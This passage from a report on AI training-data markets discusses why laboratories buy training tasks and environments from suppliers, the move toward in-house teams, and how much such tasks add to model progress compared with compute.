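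Falling purchases would be equally hard to interpret, because a laboratory that replaces a supplier with its own staff still needs the tasks. One seller described "substantially more in-housing", with laboratories building their own teams to avoid paying the seller's margin and to keep their plans secret. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has been setting up such a team. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, describes data-labelling companies as important but "not absolutely crucial", and says customers have sometimes cut their spending.

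The prices show that laboratories expect new tasks to be worth what they cost. Laboratories could have spent the money on more compute, so they evidently do not think compute is always the better purchase. Some of the benefit may be commercial, such as a model that works better in Slack. 硅星人Pro also relays claims that some customers buy problems to raise their benchmark rankings. Such a purchase is weak evidence of what a model needs to become more capable.

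New tasks can be worth buying even if progress would continue without them. The researcher who expected a gradual takeover by models thought that better environments had produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He did not expect further improvements to speed progress up, because the existing trend already depended on steady improvements. But he thought that the effort spent on environments would otherwise have gone into something nearly as useful. If so, a laboratory that could buy no more tasks would slow down somewhat while it moved its money and staff to other work.

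A laboratory could measure how much new tasks help by training two copies of a model with the same large amount of compute, one on its old tasks and the other on the old tasks plus new ones. The ablations that Chinese buyers run are probably small versions of this experiment, but the laboratories have a commercial reason to keep the results private.
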